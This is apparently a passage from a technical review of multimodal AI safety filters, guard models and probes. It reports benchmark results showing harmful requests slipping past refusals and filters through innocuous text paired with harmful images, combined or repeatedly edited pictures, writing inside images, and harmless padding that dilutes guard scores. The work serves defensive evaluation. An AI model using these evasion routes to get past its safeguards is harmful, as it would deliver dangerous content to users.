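A possible explanation comes from work on pictures. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text was explicitly harmful, but to only 53.3% when the text was innocuous and the picture revealed the danger. In 37% of the 200 failures they read, the model seemed to miss the dangerous item. In the other 63%, it responded to the item but raised no concern. For instance, it might name a firearm in the picture and then give advice about it as it would for any other object.

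To see what was happening inside the model, Xiao and colleagues compared its hidden states. For a given layer they took the average state for harmful text requests that the model refused and subtracted the average state for harmless ones:

v = μ(harmful text) − μ(harmless)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding v to these states while the model processes a new request makes a refusal more likely. The effect was strongest in layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers call refusal layers.

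They then built pairs of requests with the same dangerous picture and the same intent, one with explicitly harmful text and the other with innocuous wording. In a middle refusal layer, the two requests were close together on an axis for meaning, but the explicit wording pushed its request much further towards refusal on a separate axis. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern.

Their attention figures are weaker evidence. In the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while the dangerous parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention to the image. A picture usually takes up many more tokens than a short prompt, so a single object in it would get a small share anyway. The comparison is also between successful refusals and failures. A better comparison would include dangerous pictures that the model refused, to check whether their dangerous parts received more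 attention.

The strongest support comes from changing the model's hidden states. Xiao and colleagues calculated a second direction from harmful text requests that the model refused and harmful image-text requests that it did not. Adding this direction to the hidden states of the image-text requests made the model more likely to refuse them, so the signal that harmful words produce also promotes refusal when the harmful content is in the image. It also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

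Their repair, called safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), tries to keep the first effect and remove the second. It begins with the layer at which the direction has the most selective effect:

G = (increase in refusal score on risky requests) − (increase on harmless requests)

The best layers came just before the refusal layers. Training then adjusts the direction to preserve its effect on risky requests while affecting harmless ones as little as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. The process used 300 risky and 217 harmless examples and took about half an hour on four GPUs.

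On SIUO, a benchmark where the text and the picture are each harmless alone, SRT reduced unsafe answers from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 61.7% to 41.3% for InternVL2-8B. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything. On a harder set that pairs innocuous text with an unsafe picture, 64.5% of answers were still unsafe, down from 92.5%.

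The large drop on the VLSBench benchmark, from 34.1% to 1.5%, is less informative because the 300 risky training examples came from VLSBench. The MM-Vet result has the same problem, since the researchers used the entire benchmark both as the harmless training examples and to show that the model remained useful. Two other ability tests avoid this problem. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 2,390 to 2,389 on one and from 95.1 to 94.0 on the other.

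Developers should test such a repair on their own model before relying on it. An earlier method, ShiftDC, also corrects hidden states, and Pan and colleagues found that it lowered MiniCPM-o 2.6's harm rate on image-text requests from 62.3% to 39.5%. But when Xiao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the unsafe rates they measured rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. SRT needs access to the model's internals. It can also only transfer a signal that already exists, so it won't help a model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful text.

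### When the answer is a picture

The studies of speech and image requests judge only the words of the reply, so they can't show whether a model that refuses to write something will also refuse to draw it. Aerni and colleagues ran a small experiment on a model that replies with pictures, using feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content.

The researchers first fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which can respond with either text or images, on 50 photographs of feet and taught it to associate such pictures with an expression that rarely appears online. They then used text-only refusal training to teach the model to answer 110 requests for pictures of feet with a fixed written refusal and to agree to 110 ordinary picture requests. This training left out the rare expression, to simulate a developer who didn't know about it.

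Afterwards the model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the obscure expression. It never refused a request for something harmless.

The 24% is an average over three training runs with very different results. Two of the resulting models never refused the obscure expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time (3 × 24%). Each model received 1,024 requests containing the expression, but these were repeats of two prompts. The gap in refusal rates between the ordinary word and the expression appeared in all three runs, so its direction is fairly certain, but its size could easily be different in a fourth run.

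Aerni and colleagues attribute the result to modal aphasia. On this view, the model learned what the expression looks like without learning what it means in words, so a refusal tied to the words didn't apply to it. This is plausible because training on pictures created the link to the expression.

But both kinds of request were typed, and both asked for a picture. Only the wording differed. A text-only model might fail in the same way if its refusal training left out an unusual synonym. The experiment needed a control with no change of modality to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report asking the model what the expression means. The result shows that the refusal was narrow, but not whether modality had anything to do with it.

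Two additions would help identify the cause. One is to leave a familiar synonym out of the refusal training and test whether the model refuses requests that use it. If it doesn't, poor generalisation across wording is enough to explain the result. The other is to teach a second copy of the model, in writing, what the obscure expression means before the refusal training begins. If that copy refuses much more often, the first copy probably failed to refuse because it had not learned that meaning from text.

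The experiment clearly shows that the refusal training left the models' ability to draw intact. When the researchers used Janus-Pro's standard image mode, which skips the choice between writing and drawing, the models still produced recognisable feet. Harmon, the other open model in the study, always produces an image, so the researchers couldn't train it to refuse in this way. A product built like Harmon can't refuse by replying in text, so it needs other protection, such as a filter.

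The experiment also did not test whether a refusal to write about a subject carries over to drawing it, because all the refusal examples concerned requests for pictures. Lee and colleagues came closer by comparing text and picture requests, but the two sets had different targets.

To test directly whether refusal carries over, a developer could train a copy of the model to refuse written questions about thistles, without mentioning pictures or sound in the training. The developer would then type requests for a written description of a thistle, a drawing of one and a spoken description. A copy without this training must be able to produce all three, because otherwise an inability to draw could be mistaken for a refusal. The developer would also make requests about other flowers to check whether the model had become less willing to help in general, and repeat the training several times to see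 how much the results vary by chance.

The requests should include some that point to a thistle without naming it, such as one for Scotland's national flower. If the model refuses to describe a thistle but draws one when asked by name, the refusal training hasn't carried over from text to pictures. If it refuses every request that contains the word but answers the indirect ones in all three forms, the refusal depends too much on the word itself, and the first fix to try would be more varied refusal examples.

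## Testing separate filters on combined content

When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, the filters around it have to block either the request or the output. Each filter's ability to do this depends on the content it receives.

### What deployed products check

OpenAI publishes more about its filters than Google does. In its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes several checks. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it before image generation starts. If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model" that can process both text and images checks all inputs to the image generator and then the finished picture. When a user uploads a picture to edit, OpenAI also analyses the picture and the instruction together.

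That analysis of edits is clearly a joint filter. The other checks are harder to classify, because a model that can process both text and images may still receive them one at a time. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor gets the user's prompt when it checks the finished picture. OpenAI seems to be moving towards joint checks. In its card for Images 2.0, five months earlier, it mentioned neither the combined analysis of edits nor training the monitor to reason about a prompt's purpose. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, so some details may have changed again.

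OpenAI checks the input and output of its voice model GPT-Live-1 during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks work on the audio or on a transcript. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that text misses some features of generated audio, such as sound effects or an unexpected voice, and described extra classifiers for use alongside transcripts.

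Google gives very little detail about its safety filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists "safety filtering" among the model's protections, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that makes video with sound, mentions "advanced production filters". According to Vercel, a cloud company that offers the video model to developers, the filters apply to both prompts and finished videos. This doesn't make clear whether any filter checks the prompt and video together, or whether any checks the soundtrack. For now, Google has withheld the ability to change what people say in an existing video.

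OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 contains a rare measurement of two product checks side by side. The company ran 3,112 prompts that it had written to produce forbidden pictures, and an automatic grader marked 685 of the results as violations. OpenAI then counted how many of those 685 its prompt check and its image check would each have caught. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it |
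|---|---|---|
| **Image check caught it** | 469 | 129 |
| **Image check missed it** | 60 | 27 |

The image check alone caught 87.3%, the prompt check alone 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about

685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20

pictures. The real figure was 27, so the two checks had largely different blind spots, and keeping both was worthwhile.

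Both checks did worse in thinking mode, where the system can reason and search the web before it draws. The prompt check caught only 47.8% of 464 violating pictures, the image check caught 76.9%, and the two together caught 87.5%. A prompt check can't detect what the model will add by reasoning, as with the carnation, which may partly explain the drop. But thinking mode also turned many harmful requests into harmless pictures. Only 6.7% of its pictures were violations, compared with 22.0% in the normal mode, so the remaining violations may have been harder to catch.

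OpenAI tested the larger version of Images 2.5 as a whole system, and an unsafe picture would have reached the user for 1.09% of the test prompts. That isn't significantly different from the 1.64% for Images 2.0. The results differed widely by type of content. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, of which 20 ended in a safe picture, 172 in a block and 1 in an unsafe picture. Those for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, of which 213 ended in a safe picture, 25 in a block and 7 in an unsafe picture. So when a prompt didn't end in a safe picture, the system let an unsafe one through about 0.6% of the time for sexual content and 22% for wrongdoing. Seven pictures are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is much too large to be luck. One plausible reason is that nudity is visible in the pixels, whereas a picture that helps someone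 commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

### Two pictures and two captions

Better filters would help with the cases above, but separate filters have a limit that no improvement to them can remove. Suppose people can post a picture with a caption, and there are two captions and two pictures, one of a death cap (a deadly mushroom) and one of ordinary button mushrooms.

| | "Good to eat" | "Poisonous" |
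|---|---|---|
| **Death cap** | Harmful | A useful warning |
| **Button mushrooms** | True | Wrong, but nobody gets hurt |

Let f be 1 if the image filter flags a picture and 0 if it doesn't, and let g do the same for captions. The service blocks a post when either filter flags its part. To block the one harmful post, it needs

f(death cap) = 1 or g("good to eat") = 1

Blocking the picture also blocks the useful warning, and blocking the caption also blocks the true statement about button mushrooms. So the service must either miss the harmful post or block a harmless one, however good the two filters are. With a hundred pictures, a hundred captions and only one harmful pair, the rule has to block at least 99 harmless posts to stop that pair.

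A service can solve this particular problem without a joint filter by adding the scores from its separate filters. For example, the image filter could give a death cap 1 point and button mushrooms 0, the text filter could give "good to eat" 1 point and "poisonous" 0, and the service could block any post with a total above 1.5. Only the death cap captioned "good to eat" reaches 2. A picture that is harmful with any caption can score 2 on its own. A company that already runs two filters might therefore improve its filtering just by changing how it combines their results.

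Adding scores fails when the harm lies in a mismatch. Take photographs of two medicines, heart tablets (1) and diabetes tablets (2), and a label for each. A correct label is fine, but either wrong label could lead someone to take the wrong medicine. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores for the pictures, b₁ and b₂ the scores for the labels, and T the threshold. The service needs to block both mismatches,

a₁ + b₂ > T and a₂ + b₁ > T

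and allow both correct pairs,

a₁ + b₁ ≤ T and a₂ + b₂ ≤ T

Adding the first two lines gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2T. Adding the other two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2T. These can't both be true, so no choice of scores satisfies all four lines.

A more complex formula doesn't help either, as long as a higher score never makes a block less likely. Suppose picture 1 scores at least as high as picture 2. The service has to block picture 2 with label 1, so it also blocks picture 1 with label 1, which is the correct label for picture 1. If picture 2 has the higher score, the service blocks picture 2 with its correct label, label 2, for the same reason.

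The system would work if the image filter passed the name of the medicine it recognises to another component, which compared it with the label. That component would be a joint filter, even if the developer called it something else, because it compares the contents of the picture with those of the label.

The proof also assumes that the service's operators want to keep the harmless posts. The operators of an app for small children might be willing to block every picture of a wild mushroom.

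### Pairs that are harmful only together

In 2020, Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built Hateful Memes, a dataset for this problem. Its 10,000 memes include near-copies of hateful ones in which a different picture or caption makes the meme harmless. A classifier given only the picture or only the caption can't tell a hateful meme from a copy that shares that part. People classified the memes with about 85% accuracy, compared with about 65% for the best model in the original study. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model, another form of the adding rule, reached about 60%, barely better than the text model alone.

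Models have improved greatly since then, and current ones can read a picture and a caption together without special training, but they still have difficulty with harmful combinations. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents a benchmark of 8,187 pairs of real photographs and short texts. One pairs a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide.

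Three people labelled the picture alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers content that touches on a harmful subject without intending harm, such as a history lesson. There are 27 possible combinations of labels, of which 17 appeared. Some of the others can't occur because the annotators labelled a pair unsafe whenever its text was clearly unsafe.

The researchers then asked models to choose the right label for the pair. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when the picture and text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time, so some models did worse than chance, presumably because they tended to call harmless-looking pairs safe. The scoring is a little harsh for judging a filter, since it counted "borderline"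 as a wrong answer for an unsafe pair, even though a filter could still act on that label.

In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly when it judged them alone, so better recognition of each part wouldn't directly fix those errors. The models also tended to make the opposite mistake, calling a whole pair unsafe if either part was unsafe, even when people considered the pair borderline. This is close to the block-if-either rule, even though the models received both parts together. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter assesses the combination just because it receives both parts.

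Asking the models to assess the picture, then the text, then the combination helped only the weaker models. GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. People scored 91.0, although that figure is slightly inflated because Palaskar and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included the annotator's own vote.

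These were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, used as classifiers with a simple prompt. A dedicated product filter or a current model could do considerably better. The results are best taken as a warning about how to test. If most pairs in a developer's test set have an obviously unsafe part, a filter can score 90% and still miss the pairs that are unsafe only in combination.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, February 2026) tests how models answer such pairs instead of how they label them. Most of its 7,405 pairs test whether misleading text can make a model misdescribe a picture. The safety part has 1,087 pairs in which the picture and the question each look low-risk. Across 16 models, the share of suitable responses ranged from 36.2% for Ovis2.5-9B to 70.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.6%.

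The most useful part of the study is a control in which the researchers had Gemini merge each picture and question into one written sentence with the same meaning, then gave that sentence to 13 of the models. Twelve were safer with the sentence than with the original pair, although Qwen3-VL-8B was safer by only 0.2 points. The median gap was 8.3 points.

Merging the picture and question into one sentence converts the picture to text and also does part of the model's reasoning for it. Whoever writes "Is this death cap good to eat?" has already recognised the mushroom and connected it with the question, so the tested model only has to notice a danger stated in one place. The gap therefore reflects both changes, and the study can't separate their effects. The finding does suggest an easy experiment for developers, in which a model describes the whole post in a sentence and the existing text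 filter checks that description.

High safety scores in *CSR-Bench* sometimes came from refusing too much. The benchmark includes 296 harmless picture-and-text pairs that sound alarming, such as talk of violence in a video game. Qwen3-VL-8B, the safest model, responded properly to only 63.1% of these, compared with 90.0% for Ovis2.5-9B, the least safe. Gemini 3 Pro reached 93.4% with a safety score close to the best, so a model can be safe without refusing too much. All 13 models in the control experiment also handled these harmless requests worse as a picture with text than as a single sentence.

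### Combining pictures and editing them repeatedly

In the examples so far, the danger is in what the user sends or posts, but an image generator can also combine harmless inputs into a harmful image. UniSAFE, the March 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, covers seven combinations of input and output, four of which produce an image. In these four, the user can request an image in words, ask for changes to an uploaded image, ask for two images to be combined, or build up an image over several rounds of editing.

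UniSAFE's four picture tasks all target the same 781 harmful results, so they can be compared more directly than the text and picture requests discussed earlier, which had different targets. In the editing and combining tasks, the researchers tried to make each input look harmless. Three AI models judged the outputs, and their average ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.962). The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a policy violation for the five models that could do all four tasks.

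| Model | Words only | One edit | Two pictures combined | Repeated editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 produced the most violations when asked to combine pictures, about a third more than for direct requests in words. For Gemini 2.5, combining pictures was marginally the safest of the four kinds of request, and repeated editing was the worst. The three open models produced the most violations on direct requests in words, as did the other open models that could edit pictures.

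The likely explanation is that the open models ran without a product's filters. With no filter to evade, spreading the harmful idea over several ingredients only makes the task harder, so a weaker model more often fails to produce the intended picture. OmniGen2's 17.4% for repeated editing is probably due more to poor editing than to safety behavior.

For the two commercial products, every refusal of a picture request came from the surrounding system rather than from the model's own reply. GPT-5's rise from 26.4% to 34.8% therefore probably means that the filters missed more. Gemini 2.5's result for combined pictures is ambiguous, because its filters may handle that task well or the model may combine pictures badly enough to spoil some of the harmful ones.

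On the benchmark's text tasks, GPT-5 broke policy on 6.2% of requests, compared with 12.7% of requests that needed a picture and text together, with the same set of targets. Gemini 2.5 broke policy at nearly the same rate on both, 36.4% for text and 36.0% for combined requests. Both products are from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

Lee and colleagues conclude that existing single-modality filters can't handle the reasoning these tasks require. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested whole products, not individual filters. It also overlooks that each of the four picture tasks produces a single picture. Even if the inputs were innocent, the harm is in that picture, and an image filter could detect it if it could interpret the picture correctly. Every violation in the table means that the check on the finished picture failed or didn't exist.

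The same reasoning applies to repeated editing. A check that compares each new instruction with the current picture evaluates only a small change each time. Gradual editing doesn't affect a check that evaluates each finished picture from scratch. That check is inadequate only when the picture's meaning depends on something outside it, such as an earlier message in which the user explained its purpose.

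### Writing inside pictures

A picture can also contain text, which then reaches the user without going through the filter for typed replies. If a chatbot's text filter blocks a page of instructions, it would not block the same page drawn as a poster, because it doesn't check text inside images.

This was a minor problem when image generators produced garbled lettering. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) presented reliable text in pictures as an ability of the model, and by April 2026 the company was describing dense text as a strength of Images 2.0. Google DeepMind recommends its Flash-Lite image model for intricate diagrams and posters with clear text, but says small print and long paragraphs still come out badly. Poor lettering limits how much a single picture from that model can reveal, and this limit will disappear as the model improves.

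OpenAI's two cards show how a developer can deal with this. The image version of its biology policy covers pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make toxins. For Images 2.0, the company tested its monitor on 772 pictures in that risk category. OpenAI says the monitor's recall (the share of harmful pictures it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were right) were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no figures. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached the "High" level when writing its answers to biology and cybersecurity tests inside pictures, but OpenAI still applies the safeguards for a "High" biology risk.

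The obvious repair for plain writing is to run character-recognition software on each finished picture and send the words to the text filter. The two steps multiply each other's errors. If the software reads 95% of the pictures well enough and the filter catches 90% of the harmful text it receives, together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

which is a little worse than for typed text but far better than nothing.

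Running a text filter on the words in an image works much less well for diagrams. The labels on a drawing of how to take cuttings from a carnation might be "1", "2", "4 cm" and "cut here". A text filter would find nothing to block in that list, and a classifier that looks only for objects would detect a plant and a knife. The instructions come from the position of each label on the drawing. A tester can measure the difference by setting the text filter to block a harmless subject, such as growing carnations. The tester then submits the same instructions as typed text, as writing in a picture and as a labelled diagram, and compares how often the system blocks each.

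Writing in uploaded pictures creates the same gap for inputs. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful picture-text pairs in ten languages, about half with the danger mainly in the picture and the rest with it mainly in the text. The pictures in the first group are divided equally into images without writing, images of writing, and images with both. Models were on average less safe in languages with plentiful training data when the danger was in the picture, and less safe in the other languages when it was in the text. The study tested models, not filters, but it gives developers a reason to check that whatever system reads the writing in pictures can handle all their users' languages.

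### Which failures better separate filters could fix

The pairs in *Lingua-SafetyBench* differ from those in *VLSU*. When one part of a pair carries most of the danger, a good enough filter for that part can catch it. A developer should therefore find out why the present filters fail before adding a joint filter, which costs more to run. The failures have three main causes, which need different fixes.

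| Why the filter fails | Example | Could better separate filters fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm exists only in the combination | A photograph of a death cap, with "good to eat" typed underneath | Not in general, though adding scores solves some cases |
| The harm moves to an output that no filter checks | "Death caps are good to eat" appears as writing in a picture, and only typed text goes through a filter | Yes, by adding a filter for that output |
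| The filter understands less than the generator | The prompt asks for a poster recommending "the mushroom that killed Emperor Claudius", and the text filter doesn't recognise the death cap of the traditional story | Mostly, by using a stronger filter |

The third failure can return after a developer has fixed it. Leng and colleagues found that models with better understanding made more unsafe pictures when external filters were off, so a filter that worked well can become inadequate when the generator is upgraded. OpenAI describes its first check on requests as a set of classifiers in the Images 2.0 card and as a language model in the 2.5 card, which is the kind of upgrade that helps a filter keep up with the generator. Even a very capable text filter will be inadequate if the generator can use something the filter never receives, such as a web search or a picture from earlier in the conversation.

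A developer can sort its failures using the labelling method from *VLSU*. For every harmful output that got through, reviewers judge each part alone, with the rest hidden. If no part is harmful alone, the harm comes from the combination. If a part is harmful alone, the developer checks whether any filter received it. If none did, the part was unchecked, and if one did, the filter failed to recognise it as harmful. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise, for example, a death cap mushroom, or they will mistake the filter's failure for harm from the combination.

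Inputs need the same test, but a failure there doesn't mean that a separate output filter would also fail. Two uploaded pictures may be harmful only in combination, as in UniSAFE, and still produce one picture that is plainly harmful by itself. No filter that checks each upload separately could catch that case, but a better image filter on the output would.

For the remaining combinations, the developer needs test sets like the mushroom example, where each harmful pair is accompanied by harmless pairs that reuse its picture and its caption. In a set of four pairs with one harmful pair, a filter that never blocks anything judges three of them correctly. In a mismatch set like the one with the tablets, a filter that adds separate scores for the picture and the text can also get three right. An average accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that a filter relates the picture to the text, so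 a filter should get credit for a set only if it handles all four pairs correctly.

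## Choosing and testing a filter that reads all modalities together

A developer who needs to catch harmful combinations can choose among several filter designs, which differ in the information they use to decide. Most can check finished outputs as well as requests.

| Design | What it receives | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert everything to text, then filter the text | Transcripts and written descriptions | Whatever the conversion leaves out | Delay from the conversion |
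| Combine scores from separate filters | Scores for each modality | Combinations for which nobody wrote a rule | Writing and maintaining the rules |
| One guard model for all modalities | The original text, pictures and sound together | Combinations unlike its training examples | A large model runs on every request |
| Probe on the generator's internal states | Numbers inside the generator while it works | Any subject the developer didn't fit it for | Little computing, but a new fit for every generator |
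| Check on the finished output | The picture, sound or video itself | Harm that depends on the request, unless it gets that too | The system has already paid for the generation |

### Converting everything to text

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* concluded in 2025, from the behavior of commercial audio moderation products, that most seem to transcribe speech and then filter the transcript.

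Transcripts can leave out important sounds. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested voice agents on calls where the words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do, for instance because a second person is coaching the caller. The transcripts omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. Improving transcription is not a reliable fix. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), which covers video and live-stream moderation, reports that a model's moderation can get worse even as its transcription improves.

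Adding a written description of the caller's delivery recovers some of the loss. When Mangla gave a text-only model this description along with the words, the model scored 0.76 on emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule. No system working from the audio without such a description scored above 0.57. The descriptions came from the test's own specification. A real system would have to write them from the recording and would probably do worse.

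Giving a judge the audio as well as the transcript doesn't always help. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) had audio models rate the safety of 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn. Having both the audio and the transcript helped some models but interfered with others' ratings.

### Combining separate scores

AudioGuard, which Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, built for speech and other sounds, has one classifier for the waveform and another for the transcript. The first gives scores s for things like a child's voice or gunfire, and the second gives scores c for subjects like fraud or sexual content. A typical rule blocks the audio when

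s(child's voice) ≥ τ₁ and c(sexual content) ≥ τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. A developer can change the rules without retraining either classifier, but each rule covers only a combination that somebody thought of in advance.

AudioGuard averaged 0.871 accuracy across seven test sets, compared with 0.740 for Gemini 3 as a single judge. Most of this lead comes from the three sets in the researchers' own benchmark, where AudioGuard averaged 0.87 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.61. On the four outside sets, the averages were 0.88 and 0.84. The scoring also required the right label for both the sound and the content, so Gemini 3 could lose a point for failing to identify a child's voice even if it had correctly judged the words unsafe. A real filter would still have blocked the clip in that case.

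AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per sample on a local machine, and Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds through an online service, so some of the difference may be network delay.

### OmniGuard

A guard model is a language model trained to judge safety. Zhu, Wen and colleagues introduced one for text, images, video and audio in *OMNIGUARD* (December 2025). They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts all four, on more than 210,000 examples. Each example had a safety label, a list of any violations and an explanation written by another model. OmniGuard produces its own label, list and explanation for each input.

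The explanations helped a little, raising the F1 score by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality compared with training on labels alone. On two of three benchmarks that combine modalities, training on labels alone made the original model less accurate. But writing an explanation adds time to every check.

OmniGuard scored higher on average than the separate text and image guards. On text, the larger version averaged 77.2 F1, and the best text-only guard, ThinkGuard, averaged 71.9. On images, the two versions averaged about 75 and LlavaGuard averaged 70.9, although LlavaGuard scored higher on its own benchmark. For video and audio, the researchers compared OmniGuard only with general-purpose models, so the study doesn't show whether it beats specialised guards.

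They also trained versions with one modality left out, then tested them on both the missing modality and the others.

| Modality tested | F1 when in training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Transfer was substantial, since the guard's score fell by at most 3.4 points on any modality left out of its training data. The published averages, 81.8 and 79.4, match the averages of only the first three rows. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8.

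Audio scored about 65 either way, but that score combines two very different results. In the main tests, the larger OmniGuard scored 87.8 on written prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice, but 43.7 on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech. The version trained without text did worse on the synthetic recordings. OmniGuard therefore seems to have learned about harmful speech largely from harmful text, which helps when the harm is in the words. Developers can't rely on this transfer for harm in voices or other sounds.

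### Newer guards and an outside test

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *GuardReasoner-Omni* from the same base model as OmniGuard, using 181,000 examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, they applied reinforcement learning to cases where the guard's answers were inconsistent, and penalized long reasoning only when the verdicts were right. The guard judges both the request and the reply. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 91.9 F1 on requests with images, far ahead of the image-and-text guards in the comparison. On text requests it scored 83.8, slightly behind the small text-only guard Qwen3Guard at 84.3. On text replies it scored 75.3, compared with 78.8 for the best Qwen3Guard.

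*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared both guards with others on nearly 184,000 samples from 37 sources. In the selected results below, the first two columns show the percentage of harmful inputs caught, and the last two show the percentage of harmless inputs wrongly flagged.

| Guard | Text and picture harmful only together | Harmful video alone | Harmless picture with suspicious wording | Blank picture |
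|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 8 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73 | 8 | 74 | 0 |
| MultiGuard | 51 | 98 | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 31 | 37 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58 | 65 | 25 | 0 |

OmniGuard caught only 8% of the pairs that were harmful in combination, the cases that justify a joint filter. The base model, before safety training, had caught 29%, so the training seems to have made detection of these pairs worse while greatly reducing false alarms. OmniGuard still ranked among the better guards on the benchmark's overall score, so a guard can score well overall and still miss most harmful combinations.

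GuardReasoner-Omni caught far more of these pairs (73%), but it also flagged 74% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording and 37% of ordinary voice requests. Its detection rate is hard to interpret without a test on harmless pairs built from the same pictures and sentences. It scored close to 100% on VLSBench, but its training set included data from that benchmark.

MultiGuard is a small classifier that works from a multimodal model's internal states. Its high score on video means little, since it also flagged 55% of blank videos. Blank pictures and silent clips are easy to make, and every guard test should include them.

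### Teaching a guard about combinations

PerceptGuard, from August 2026, addresses combinations more directly. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, had the guard score each part of a training request separately (rᵢ) and then the whole request (r). If the parts were harmless alone but harmful together, training penalised the guard unless

r ≥ max(rᵢ) + 0.2

If everything was harmless, it penalised the guard unless

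r ≤ max(rᵢ) + 0.05

A third rule stopped harmless material from lowering the score of a request that contained one harmful part. Together, these rules raised the share of harmful requests caught on the researchers' own benchmark from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training on explanations and on labels for how a request expresses its purpose raised that share to 86.1%. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71.5%, and six guards that each cover only some modalities caught between 9.7% and 59.6%.

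That last comparison is unfair to separate filters, because a company would run several together. In this benchmark, 1,450 of the 11,024 harmful requests had no part that was harmful alone. A perfect set of separate filters could therefore catch

(11,024 − 1,450) / 11,024 ≈ 86.8%

which is about what PerceptGuard achieved. Real filters are far from perfect, but the benchmark can't show that a joint guard beats a good set of separate ones, because nobody tested such a set.

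Adding harmless parts to an input can also make a joint guard more likely to miss a harmful one. When Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful part fixed and added harmless parts around it, GuardReasoner-Omni's detection rate fell from 73% to 56%. Separate filters avoid this weakness, since adding harmless pictures doesn't change a text filter's score for a harmful sentence.

### A probe inside the generator

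Many image generators run each denoising step twice, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference to push the picture towards the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a probe from this existing calculation. It takes the difference in internal states,

Dₜ = Hₜ(with prompt) − Hₜ(without prompt)

at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier then turns summaries of these differences into a risk score. If the score is too high, generation stops at step 15, which saved more than 60% of the time on stopped pictures.

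With the false alarm rate set at 5% for every method, the probe caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts on average, depending on the generator. A text classifier caught about 25%, and the best of the three prompt checks caught about 43%. Several of the test collections contain prompts written to get past text filters, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary prompts.

A probe might be especially useful for leakage because it works after the language part has sent its conditioning signal. It could in principle detect a carnation that the prompt never named, though Li and colleagues didn't test for inferred content. They fitted a separate probe for each generator and subject, and covered only nudity and violence. A dangerous diagram may not have as clear an internal signature as those subjects do.

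A filter can also exceed its false-alarm limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested probes on language-model agents and found that, in one setting, a probe with a false-alarm limit of 10% flagged 18.7% of harmless test cases. It also found that extracting the internal states added almost no delay.

### Checking outputs and live speech

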